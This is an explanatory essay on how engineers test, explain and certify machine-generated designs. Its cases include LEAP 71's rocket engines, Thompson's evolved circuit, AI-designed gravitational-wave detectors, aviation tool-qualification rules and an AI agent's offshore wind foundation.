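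In a hypothetical test, engineers fire five copies of an engine and measure the peak wall temperature in each. The average is 500 °C, the standard deviation is 15 °C, and material tests have shown that the wall fails at 600 °C. Counting the five successes shows, with 90% confidence, that the engine is at least 63% reliable. If the temperatures follow a normal distribution, the measurements show with the same confidence that at least 99% of engines will stay below the limit. According to standard statistical tables, that conclusion requires the average of five measurements to be at least 4.7 standard deviations below the limit, or about 70 °C here. The measured average is 100 °C below it.

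The gain comes from knowing how the wall fails, so it applies only to overheating. The same five firings could reveal almost nothing about a valve that sticks once in 50 starts.

Engineers can also run an engine for longer than it will ever need to run in service. The benefit depends on how the risk of failure changes with age, which they describe with a number, β. The risk falls with age if β is below 1, as with manufacturing faults that show up early. It stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1, as with wear. If engine i completes tᵢ service lives and none of the engines fails, the estimated chance of failure during one service life is

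1 − exp(−ln 2 / Σtᵢ^β)

at 50% confidence. For the standard's four engines, with one tested for four lives and three for two, this reproduces the figures that Murphy and colleagues give:

| Type of failure | β | Chance of failure in one service life |
|---|---|---|
| Early faults | 0.5 | 10% |
| Random failures | 1 | 7% |
| Early wear-out | 3 | 0.8% |
| Late wear-out | 6 | 0.02% |

The long test is very informative about wear. With β at 6, one engine that survives four lives provides as much evidence as 4⁶ = 4,096 engines that survive one life each. The test is much less informative about random failures. Also, 50% confidence is a lenient standard, and at 90% confidence the 7% becomes 21%.

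Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that even this demanding programme doesn't prove high reliability by statistics alone. They also rely on safety margins, control of materials and manufacture, and an acceptance firing of each engine. They insist that "there is no substitute for test", but they encourage simulation, especially for conditions a ground test can't reproduce.

A new shape may still fail in a way that nobody thought to calculate, even if it is far from every known limit. This makes repeated firings more valuable, because they can expose such failures.

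### Testing the generator or the engine

LEAP 71 switched its first engine from alcohol and nitrous oxide to kerosene and liquid oxygen two weeks before manufacture, and Noyron generated a new design. That flexibility is useful, but the new engine started with no test record. If every engine differs from the last, each is fired at most a few times, which is too few to establish its reliability by counting successes alone.

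A firing can inform later engines by testing the design rules they share with the tested engine, such as the formula for heat transfer or the assumed roughness of a printed channel. Later engines can then use the corrected values. Before the first firing, Kayser told TCT Magazine that the measured temperatures would differ from the predictions and that the company would use the measurements to calibrate its model.

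LEAP 71 chooses very different engines for this purpose because it believes that similar ones would provide a narrower range of data. This is a good way to find mistakes in a rule. Suppose heat transfer rises with the coolant's speed to the power 0.8, but the program uses 0.7. Engineers could adjust a constant until the program matched one engine exactly, and it would keep matching repeat firings at that speed. An engine with a different coolant speed would expose the mistake, because the program would be wrong by 7% at twice the speed and by more than 20% at ten times the speed.

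The results so far show that success with one engine doesn't automatically carry over to another. The June 2024 engine cooled better than expected, and LEAP 71 updated its thermal models. Its next engine with a new layout, the 5 kN aerospike, ran hotter than intended. The company attributes this to the oxygen flow through the spike, which the June engine didn't have. LEAP 71 later used the same version of its physics rules to design a 20 kN bell engine that ran steadily and a 20 kN aerospike that had trouble starting. The start-up rules clearly need more work for the aerospike, though the steady-state rules may be sound for both engines.

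Engineers could measure a generator's reliability directly by freezing the software, choosing 20 specifications at random from a stated range, and firing each resulting engine once. If all 20 worked, the engineers could say with 90% confidence that at least 89% of new engines from that range would work on their first firing. LEAP 71's record of an engine every four weeks for 18 months also comes to about 20 engines, but it isn't equivalent to this test because the company hasn't published a full list of results and keeps changing the software. It generated the 5 kN aerospike with version g.2c of Noyron, and TCT Magazine reported soon after the test that the company had already reached g.2e.

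The same issue affects Lissner's claim that Noyron's small kerosene engines now work the first time. It may be true, but a customer can't assess it without knowing how many engines LEAP 71 fired, how it chose them, and what it counted as working.

Even a perfect record of first firings can't show whether the risk of failure is shared by all the designs or confined to a few. Every design might have a 5% chance of failing each time it fires, or 5% of the designs might always fail while the rest never do. In both cases, the chance that 20 different engines all pass once is 36%. The difference matters to a customer who has bought one design, because an engine that has passed once will keep passing in the second case but still has a 5% chance of failing on every flight in the first. Engineers can only find out which is true by firing some of the designs many times.

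The generator's record would be more useful if it included measurements as well as passes. LEAP 71 says that the pressures and temperatures in the 20 kN tests fell within the expected ranges, but the wider the range, the easier that is. If the company published its predictions before each firing and the measurements afterwards, engineers could calculate the typical error. Suppose that across 20 varied engines the errors in predicted wall temperature averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 30 °C. According to the statistical tables used earlier, a new design from the same range of engines would need a predicted temperature about 92 °C below the limit to give 90% confidence that 99% of such designs stay under it.

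This would help most during development. Engineers who know a generator's errors should need fewer redesigns to get a working engine, and could concentrate their tests on the features with the least evidence behind them. Once they had chosen a design to fly, they would still need to test several copies of that engine over many more starts.

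## Designs that work for reasons nobody can explain

A test firing shows how an engine behaves under the conditions tested, and engineers use their understanding of the engine to predict how it will behave under other conditions. Some generated designs pass their tests even though nobody, including the people who ran the software, can explain how they work. Whether engineers can verify such a design depends largely on how fully the tests cover the conditions it will face in use.

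### The circuit with disconnected cells

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex set out to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. He describes the work in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996).

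The circuit occupied 100 cells in one corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip that people can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

An evolutionary search chose the settings, starting with 50 random configurations. It tested each configuration on the real chip, whereas the search for the ST5 antenna used a simulator. A computer loaded the configuration, played ten half-second tones and compared the average output voltages for the two frequencies. Each trial took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could see no errors in the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope.

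Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, froze each one at a constant value, and left it frozen if the circuit still worked as well as before. This left 32 cells that could not be frozen. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

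A reviewer with only the wiring diagram would have thought those cells were useless and might have deleted them. The diagram shows the connections the chip's makers intended, but the search kept anything that improved the score, including side effects that chip designers normally try to suppress.

### A light bulb and an open window

The circuit also worked well on tones that the search had never used. Its output was steady at 5 volts for tones of 4.5 kHz and above, and at 0 volts for tones of 1.6 kHz and below, so both target tones were well within the steady ranges.

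The circuit tolerated temperature changes less well. During the search the chip had stayed within 5 °C of 31 °C. Thompson heated it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When the chip was hot, the output for the faster tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts, and when it was cold, the output for the slower tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. Both faults were small, but the one in the cold appeared less than 3 °C below the range in which the circuit had worked perfectly.

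Thompson also loaded the circuit into a different region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. His paper reports no test on a second chip. He raised the possibility that the circuit would fail on other chips, and popular accounts often say that it did.

The temperature fault didn't surprise him. Without a clock, the circuit could only measure time by the natural delays of its components, and those delays change with temperature. This explanation of the circuit is very incomplete, but it was enough for him to know what to test. He had to measure the temperature at which the faults began because he couldn't predict it.

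For a practical version, Thompson proposed running each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that it would score well only if it worked on all of them. He warned that this might fail because nobody can try every combination of conditions.

### Radio chips that look random

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has generated wireless chip components that are also hard to explain. At the frequencies these chips use, the shape of a piece of metal determines which signals it passes, splits or blocks. Engineers usually begin with a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how the Princeton group and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras instead began with the behaviour they wanted. A neural network predicted how each candidate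 pattern of metal would respond to signals, and an evolutionary search used these predictions to choose among them.

The team's chips performed much as predicted, according to the same article. *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024), a conference paper from the group, describes a compact amplifier that covers 23.6 to 37.3 GHz, a wide range for a single amplifier. Wireless Design Online (2025) quotes Sengupta as saying of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," and reports that the method cuts weeks of skilled work to hours.

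The physics of the structures Sengupta describes is understood. The standard equations of electromagnetism apply to any pattern of metal, and a simulator can solve them for a random-looking shape as well as for a coil. But engineers lack a simple account of which part of the pattern does what.

Engineers can verify the metal structure without knowing why it works because it is linear. If the input doubles, the output doubles, and the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. An engineer who has measured the response at every frequency of interest can therefore calculate what the structure will do to any signal in that range. Signals also pass equally well in both directions, so a structure with n connections needs only n(n + 1)/2 response curves, or ten for four connections.

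These measurements leave some gaps. An amplifier also contains transistors, which aren't linear, so engineers have to test it at several signal strengths. Temperature, small manufacturing errors and any other metal later placed nearby shift the curves. But engineers know about these effects in advance, whereas Thompson had to freeze the disconnected cells to learn that they mattered.

The software also produces designs that don't work, and Sengupta told Electronics For You that people are still needed to catch them. A detailed simulation should expose many of these faults, because the search relies on a neural network's predictions, which are faster but less accurate than the simulation. Measurements can expose faults that the simulation misses, and engineers can do both checks without being able to explain the shape.

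Later projects are more ambitious. Princeton University (2025) announced that it would lead a US effort to design wireless chips with AI, and *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* extends the group's approach from single structures to the layout of whole radio circuits. A team in Florida used a similar method with 3D printing to make a four-port power splitter for 10 GHz, and FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that measurements confirmed the design. Whole circuits will be harder to verify than single structures because they have more transistors and their parts can interact in more ways.

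### Detectors that exist only in calculation

Physicists can't yet test the gravitational-wave detectors that software has designed, because nobody has built one. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, sends laser light back and forth along two arms 4 km long to detect changes in their relative length smaller than the width of a proton.

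Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, started from a simulated grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers with up to several hundred adjustable settings. The software can also change the layout by setting a mirror to fully transparent, which in effect removes it, much as topology optimisation removes metal. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search had found more than 50 designs that were more sensitive in simulation than LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade. To make the comparison fair, the team had first optimised Voyager's own settings for each type of signal.

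The largest gain was for signals from neutron stars that have just merged, for which one design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times (4.1³) the volume of space.

The team caught two serious problems. When the software calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search produced detectors with very narrow peaks at those frequencies and poor performance between them, so the researchers used 100 frequencies. Later, they found that simplified versions of their best designs had far too much thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings. They traced this to very short cavities, the spaces between pairs of mirrors. Longer cavities allow a wider beam, which averages out more of the motion. The team raised the minimum length from 10 cm to 5 m and ran the optimisation again.

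### How physicists worked out three of the designs

Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told Quanta Magazine in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he would have called such a design ridiculous if students had brought it to him. The team took months to understand it.

Krenn and colleagues began by removing parts. Software tried making each mirror or beam splitter fully transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if the sensitivity hardly fell. The researchers then experimented on what was left. In a design for detecting supernovae, some mirrors weigh only 10 grams, so the light pushes them noticeably. When the researchers set the mirrors' mass to infinity in the simulation, so that the light could not move them, the signal became about a thousand times weaker. The design therefore amplifies the signal through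 the pressure of light on the mirrors, which they recognised as a new version of a known effect called an optical spring.

The strangest part of another design was an L-shaped section with a laser at the far end of each arm. They also replaced this with the corresponding section from Voyager, and the detector's response stayed the same, so the odd layout does the same job as Voyager's. The rest of that design uses a 3 km cavity to reduce quantum noise, much as physicists had proposed decades earlier.

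The team explained three of the AI's detector designs in detail, so the German magazine Spektrum's claim that nobody understands why the design works is wrong for those three. It may well be right for many of the others. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, says that many of the tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers.

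The explanations were useful in practice. The L-shaped section needs two lasers that stay exactly out of step, which is difficult with current technology. Because the researchers knew why the lasers had to be out of step, they could suggest splitting the light from one laser instead. But to make the neutron-star design simple enough to follow, they accepted half the sensitivity of the original. If that loss applies evenly across the signal's frequencies, the simplified detector covers only an eighth of the volume of space that the original would.

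When nobody has built a detector, explaining how its design works also helps check the simulator. The search may have exploited an error in the program, and running the program again won't reveal it. If physicists can show that the design relies on a known effect, they have a separate reason to believe the result. Krenn's group had already checked a design for a tabletop quantum optics experiment this way. Krenn was convinced that the software's design was wrong until a separate mathematical analysis showed it was correct. A team in China led by Xiao-Song Ma then built the experiment, and it worked, according to Quanta Magazine.

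Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists effects that the detector calculations leave out, including ground vibration and mirror misalignment, and warns that adding them could change which designs are best. It also lists laser noise as missing, although the paper says the calculations included it. Some beam splitters would have to match their intended reflectivity to within about 0.1%. The group suggests building a small prototype at Caltech, which could test the main physical effects of one design but not its full-scale sensitivity.

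### Proof without explanation

Engineers verify digital chips in a different way. They describe the logic that the chip must carry out, and software then turns the description into gates and decides where to put millions of them. No person could follow every choice the software makes, but separate programs check the result, so it matters little whether the placement program uses hand-written rules or machine learning.

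One of these checks the spacing and width of every wire against the factory's rules. Another extracts the circuit from the finished layout and confirms that it matches the intended one. A third compares the logic of two circuits. Suppose the specification says that an output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

and the software has produced

(a or b) and not (a and b)

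The checker joins the two circuits so that a final gate gives 1 whenever their outputs differ. It then searches for inputs that produce a 1, and if it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent. With two inputs, an engineer could try all four combinations. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ combinations, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 10²² years. A checker can quickly determine whether two such circuits are equivalent by using their logical structure.

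The proof may be millions of steps long and explain nothing to a human reader, but it covers every input, which no set of tests could do. However, it only shows that the design meets its specification, and engineers can specify the wrong thing.

It also holds only if the gates behave as ideal switches, and Thompson pointed out that those in his circuit did not. A checker would have treated the disconnected cells as irrelevant and approved a version without them, which would not have worked on the real chip. Chip designers avoid this problem by keeping wires apart, using a clock to make gates wait until signals have settled, and leaving margins in voltage and timing. These restrictions rule out many clever circuits, including Thompson's, but they make the logical model reliable enough for a proof to apply to the real chip.

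### Why an engine has no complete specification

A logic circuit has a finite set of inputs, so its specification can list the correct output for each. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a rocket engine, because its inputs include propellant temperatures, valve timings, vibration, the roughness of every channel and the damage from earlier firings. These vary continuously, and engineers can't be sure the list is complete.

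Even a precise requirement may be impossible to prove. "Pressure waves must die away within a tenth of a second" is clear, but no set of equations predicts the burning spray accurately enough to guarantee that a new injector will meet it. Engineers also can't isolate an engine's parts from each other the way chip designers isolate gates. Vibration from a pump can crack a pipe that has nothing to do with the pump's job. A diagram of the propellant flow wouldn't show this influence, which is much like that of Thompson's disconnected cells.

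Engineers can formally check some parts of an engine. They can prove that the control software never opens the main fuel valve before the igniter is lit, as long as the ignition sensor works. A program can also confirm that every wall in the design file is at least 1 mm thick and that every channel has an exit for powder. These checks work equally well on human and generated designs, but they don't show that the engine will survive a firing.

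### The F-1's 2,000 firings

People have also flown engines they couldn't fully explain. Five F-1 engines, each with a thrust of about 6,700 kN, powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Early versions of the engine had combustion instability, which destroyed several of them on the test stand. In 1962 NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, began a programme to fix it.

The engineers couldn't predict from theory which injector would be stable, so they tried many. They changed the size and angle of the holes and added baffles, metal walls that stand out from the injector's face and break up waves travelling across the chamber. They also ran bomb tests, setting off small charges in the running engine. Baffles divided the final injector's face into 13 compartments, and the waves from a bomb died away within about a tenth of a second.

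This effort is usually put at about 2,000 full-scale firings, out of some 3,200 in the engine's development. Many of the 2,000 tested injectors that the engineers then rejected, so they don't count as 2,000 successes with one design. The Saturn V later flew 13 times with 65 F-1 engines, and none of them failed. By the success-counting formula for hot-fire tests, those 65 successes alone would show with 90% confidence that the engine was at least 96.5% reliable.

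Using bombs was much more efficient than waiting for a natural disturbance. If a disturbance big enough to start the instability occurs naturally in one firing in 200, then 20 ordinary firings have only about a 10% chance of including one, while a bomb supplies it every time. But to use a bomb, the engineers had to know that pressure waves were the danger and that a sharp pulse could start them. They understood how the engine failed much better than why the final injector worked.

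### The same checks for every design

One view is that a generated design needs the same validation as any other, but engineers don't also have to explain why it works. Ryan McClelland, the NASA engineer behind the evolved structures, makes a similar argument, saying that the usual analysis, inspection and tests are enough for his brackets. He also spoke at the March 2025 astrophysics workshop, whose participants considered AI tools ready for use in instrument design. In their report on the workshop, Crill and Siegler call NASA's emphasis on reliability essential but add that it can create barriers to new technology.

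The F-1 supports this view. NASA flew astronauts on it even though nobody could derive its stability from theory, so it would be inconsistent to reject a generated injector only because nobody can derive its stability either. The Princeton structures and digital chips support it too, because measurements or proofs cover nearly everything that matters about them. Engineers could also measure the ST5 antenna in almost every direction, so they didn't need to know why each wire bent as it did.

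Standard tests were chosen for familiar designs. A standard test for a logic chip would not include a check for signals from disconnected cells, because ordinary chips don't depend on them. A generated design that works in an unfamiliar way can therefore pass the standard tests and still fail under conditions that nobody thought to test.

### What an explanation adds

The opposing view is that engineers need an explanation to predict how a design will behave outside its tests, find the cause of a failure, and change the design safely. ZME Science warns that the Princeton chips could fail in unforeseen ways and that their errors could be harder to trace.

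The argument about prediction is the strongest for engines. Suppose ten conditions might affect an engine, and each can be low, normal or high. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to test. If engineers know that only three of the conditions matter, there are only 27. Statistical test plans can cover all ten conditions with far fewer than 59,049 firings, but engineers then have to assume that complicated interactions between conditions are unimportant, and they need some knowledge of the mechanism to justify that.

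Engineers have more need to understand a fault when trials are slow and expensive. When Thompson's circuit worked less well in its new position, he continued the search without needing to know what had gone wrong. The circuit recovered in 100 generations, or about 5,000 trials, which would have taken about seven hours at five seconds each. The F-1 engineers also relied on trial and error, but their 2,000 firings took years and the budget of a national Moon programme. Few companies today could afford that, so the maker of a generated engine has much more reason than Thompson had to look for the cause of a fault. A member of the winning JARVIS team warned that the people who produced the design also need to be able to follow it.

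Engineers can often generate a new design instead of editing one they don't understand, so being unable to edit it matters less than it might seem. If a customer wants one of the Princeton structures to work at a slightly higher frequency, nobody may know which piece of metal to shorten, but engineers can use the software to find a new pattern and then measure it. A new engine design, though, would need another round of test firings. An engineer who understands the old engine can make a small change and argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies.

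Engineers need to know what limits a generated engine's wall temperature, what could start an instability, and which conditions affect each, but they don't need a reason for every curve. They can work out much of this from the physics of engines, even when the shape is new.

Where it doesn't, engineers can change one feature at a time, as Thompson and the detector physicists did. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that new analysis tools will be essential for understanding designs like theirs, but an engineer could start with an ordinary simulation. Suppose a cooling layout contains an odd junction between channels. If replacing it with a plain one leaves the predicted wall temperature unchanged, the engineer can use the plain one and has less to explain. If the predicted temperature rises by 50 K, the odd junction either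 does something useful or only appears to because of an error in the simulation, and a water-flow test of both versions could help show which.

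## Who reviews and approves a machine-designed part

After engineers have tested a generated design and explained what they can, an aviation authority decides whether the evidence is good enough if the design is for an aircraft part. For a rocket engine, that decision may be made by a space agency, or only by the company that builds the rocket and the customers who pay for the launch.

### What the authorities ask for

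Aviation has the most formal system. In the United States, a company seeking approval for a new airliner must show that the design meets every applicable rule, explain how it showed this, and certify that the design complies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then examines the evidence and makes its own finding, according to the FAA's *Notice 8110.119*. The current version, *N 8110.120*, also leaves the burden of proof with the applicant. These requirements are the same whether a person or a program designed the part.

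The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, but a launch licence protects the public and doesn't certify that an engine is reliable. The FAA limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 0.0001 per launch. In simplified form,

expected casualties = P × C

where P is the chance that the rocket fails and C is the average number of people a failure would hurt. A rocket that fails half the time can meet the limit if C is below 0.0002, which is possible when it flies over open ocean. A company that carries passengers must even tell them in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. So for an uncrewed commercial rocket, the people who judge the engine's reliability are mostly its maker, the launch customers and their insurers.

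Space agencies set requirements for their own missions. NASA demands the most evidence for crewed flights, including in its rules for printed parts, and accepts the most risk on its cheapest missions, which it calls Class D. Crill and Siegler write that validation requirements for AI-generated designs are "no different from those applied to conventional, non-AI designs". They suggest Class D missions and commercial experiments as a quick way to fly such designs. This approach would suit a bracket or an antenna better than a main engine, whose failure would usually end the mission.

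Recent official texts on AI mostly cover AI that helps operate aircraft and contain little about AI that designs parts. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* deals with systems that learn their behaviour from data. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in developing documents. There is no public sign that the FAA has issued it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has published draft guidance that extends to symbolic AI, which includes expert systems. Noyron arguably counts as symbolic AI, but the guidance covers systems in use.

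EASA comes closer to addressing generated designs in a paper it presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. More detailed rules are being drafted. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

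### Checking each engine or qualifying the generator

EASA's proposal follows a rule that already applies to aircraft software. Programmers use software tools to write and test flight code, and a mistake in one of those tools could end up in the aircraft. According to *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The standard DO-330 explains how to qualify a tool, and the FAA accepts it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

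The amount of qualification work depends on what the tool could do wrong and how dangerous a software failure would be. A failure of Level A software could be catastrophic. The table, from LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, gives the qualification level for each case, from 1 (most demanding) to 5 (least demanding).

| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and people drop other work because of it | Tool could only miss an error |
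|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

DO-330 doesn't automatically apply to rocket engines. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* explains that any field can use the standard, but the field must first set its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification. Such criteria don't seem to exist for software that generates engine designs, so what follows is only an analogy.

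Noyron produces the shape of the engine, so a mistake in Noyron becomes a mistake in the hardware. On a crewed rocket, that would put Noyron at level 1. The company that flies the engine can avoid qualifying Noyron by verifying each design with its own analysis, inspections and firings. This is safer, but the company has to repeat most of the work for every new design.

Qualifying the generator would in theory spread the cost over many engines. Engineers would write down what the program must do, test it against each requirement, and control every change to it. This works well for a program that writes flight code, because the rules of the programming language define what correct code is. For Noyron, the tests could confirm that the program calculates a throat of 5.8 cm for the 20 kN engine, but not that its heat-transfer formula is right for a new kind of spike. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*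 (Tan, 2026) draws the same distinction between a checker that applies a written specification correctly and a specification that captures what the engineers need. Qualifying a generator could therefore replace some checks of the geometry, but not the test firings.

A cheaper option is to qualify the programs that check the design. A program that measures every wall in a design file can miss a thin wall but can't create one, so it needs only level 5, provided people don't drop other checks because of it. It is also much smaller than the generator, and it works equally well on designs from Noyron, a search or a language model. This matters most for language models, because nobody can trace their choices back to written requirements and they appear unable to meet level 1.

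Updates are another reason to prefer qualified checkers. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), engineers can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, its operating environment and the requirements for its use all stay the same. After a change, they have to analyse what it affects and requalify those parts. LEAP 71 moved from version g.2c of Noyron to g.2e within weeks. If a tool uses written rules, an engineer can at least work out which calculations use a changed formula, whereas retraining a language model may change any of its answers.

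Tan tried a mixed approach on a tapered, stiffened section of an aircraft wing spar. Tan divided the structural analysis into 17 units of work and decided in advance how AI could take part in each. An AI wrote the program that generated the geometry, which passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Established software calculated the stresses, which were favourable. But Tan had also required evidence that the mesh was fine enough, and that evidence was insufficient, so the stress results didn't count as a pass and went to an engineer for judgement. This is a single case that Tan designed and ran, and Tan doesn't claim it shows that the structure is safe.

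Using a second language model to review the first one's work is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Tan cites Goel and colleagues, who observed that different models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. For example, if both models learned the same outdated value for a material property from a handbook, both would approve it.

### A wind-turbine foundation designed by an agent

The most relevant case of an outside body reviewing a generated design comes from offshore wind power. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Engineer, an agent that designed a floating steel foundation for a 20 MW turbine.

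The language model turns written requirements into a specification and decides which engineering program to run next. The design starts with a form of topology optimisation in which each cell is either solid or practically empty. The system then enlarges the layout for the new turbine. Its first guess for the horizontal scale is

s = √(P_target / P_base)

where P is the turbine's power. A layout for a 5 MW turbine would therefore become twice as wide for 20 MW. After that, another search sets the diameter and thickness of each steel tube. It looks for the lightest foundation that stays within limits on tilt, strength, vibration and fatigue. For example, the platform may tilt by no more than 5° on average while the turbine is working. A separate program simulates the turbine in wind and waves.

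When a mesh breaks, a calculation fails or a design exceeds a limit, the system applies one of a fixed set of remedies, such as a finer mesh or thicker tubes, and repeats the step. A scoring program that Yu and colleagues call the Automated Reviewer then gives each design up to 100 points. Steel use counts for 30% of the score, cost for 25%, and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life for 15% each. The search ends when a design scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on each criterion, and meets all the structural limits.

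Yu and colleagues compare the best design with TuQiang, a 20 MW floating turbine that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The generated foundation uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt against TuQiang's 278, which is 8.1% less and saves 450 tonnes across the whole foundation. Its estimated cost is also 8.1% lower, at 18,197 yuan per kilowatt against 19,800. Yu and colleagues probably calculated the cost saving from the steel saving, because multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the steel weights gives 18,197.

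The steel saving is impressive if it remains after detailed design, when engineers often add steel for joints, ladders and local reinforcement. The agent also benefited from the earlier project. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper, TuQiang's owners supplied the site data, and the team used TuQiang among other projects to calibrate the scores. Setting up the system took about three person-months. The result is useful evidence that an agent can improve on a good human design, but not that the agent could have replaced the 200 people.

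### What the approval covers

The team submitted the best design, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society (CCS), an organisation that sets and checks technical rules for ships and offshore structures. CCS granted it an Approval in Principle, which means a concept meets the relevant rules and is ready for detailed design.

The CCS experts raised three rounds of questions, first about the reasons for the design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the mooring lines and extreme weather. The team answered with further analyses and revised the design. The system had logged every calculation, so the team could trace each question to the step that produced the disputed number. Yu and colleagues also describe a protocol for withdrawing the application if the certificate would hide the AI's role.

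CCS's approval doesn't cover the detailed design, the fabrication specifications or the installation at sea. The system doesn't yet produce weld maps or inspection schedules, so engineers will have to do that work. Yu and colleagues say that breaking waves require tests in a wave basin or simulations that need a great deal of computing, and that only a full-scale prototype can show whether the foundation would survive a typhoon. For a rocket engine, the equivalent would be approval of the concept and calculations before anyone had built or fired it. The word "certifiable" in the paper's title is fair only if readers don't take it to mean "certified".

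The approval doesn't prove, as Yu and colleagues conclude, that their scoring program can predict what a regulator will accept. They submitted only one design, which met the threshold score of 85, so nobody knows whether CCS would also have approved designs that scored lower. It probably would have approved many of them, because about nine in ten earlier projects that passed a regulatory review scored below 85. More than half of the score also comes from steel use and cost, which matter more to an owner than to a safety reviewer.

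The team compared its scores with a second set based on classification rules, and the two rankings of the earlier projects had a correlation of 0.72. But the team produced both sets itself. A better test would be to send CCS several high-scoring and low-scoring designs without revealing the scores.

### Reviewing designs that take minutes to make

CCS examined one design through three rounds of questions, but nobody could do that for every design a generator produces. If software produces a design every ten minutes and a careful review takes two days, one eight-hour day of generating creates 96 days of reviewing. Software therefore has to reject most candidates, and people see only the few that pass. Those designs all look good on paper, so reviewers find it harder to stay suspicious of them.

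Research on automation suggests that people will often be too trusting. Tan summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and beginners rely too much on automated advice. They overlook problems the system doesn't flag and follow wrong recommendations, and training alone doesn't prevent this. Tan also cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. The people in that experiment judged the tone of customer reviews and answered questions from a law-school entrance test, so it is only indirect evidence about engineers, but it gives reason to doubt that a well-written design report from a language model makes the review safer.

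There seem to be few direct experiments on engineers who approve generated hardware. EASA's September paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks whether the role that a system gives people is realistic. A company could test how well its own reviewers catch errors. X-ray inspectors have to prove their skill on parts with deliberate flaws, and airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. Similarly, a manager could hide a missing load case or an outdated material strength in some design files and count how many the reviewers find. If they find half, the company should not treat a reviewer's signature as strong evidence that a design is sound.

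### What designers learn when an assistant explores for them

Reviewers find such faults more easily if they understand the design problem well, and engineers traditionally gain that understanding by trying out designs themselves. Daniel Selva of Texas A&M University reviews experiments on this in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), an issue of the International Council on Systems Engineering's magazine.

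In one study, nine engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed a group of Earth-observing satellites, with and without an AI assistant called Daphne. The engineers and Daphne together found better designs than either did alone. But when the engineers used Daphne, they scored lower on a test of what they had learned. Such tests might have engineers judge which of two designs is more likely to be among the best available compromises between cost and performance. In a study of truss structures, more automation also led to better designs and less learning.

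This loss of learning isn't inevitable. In another satellite study, the participants who used the assistant most also learned the most. Engineers told to aim for understanding learned more, but their designs were worse. Making engineers stop and reflect did not reliably help. Students who tried many designs with large random changes learned less than those who tried fewer and looked for patterns.

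These studies were small, and in several the task lasted only 10 to 30 minutes. Engineers who work on an engine for two years have much more time to learn. The pattern is still a concern for approval because, as Selva points out, search software exploits missing physics and constraints, and engineers notice such gaps by learning how the problem behaves. When the researchers adapted the assistant to each engineer's level of expertise, the engineers trusted it more but didn't learn more, which is also worrying for reviewers.

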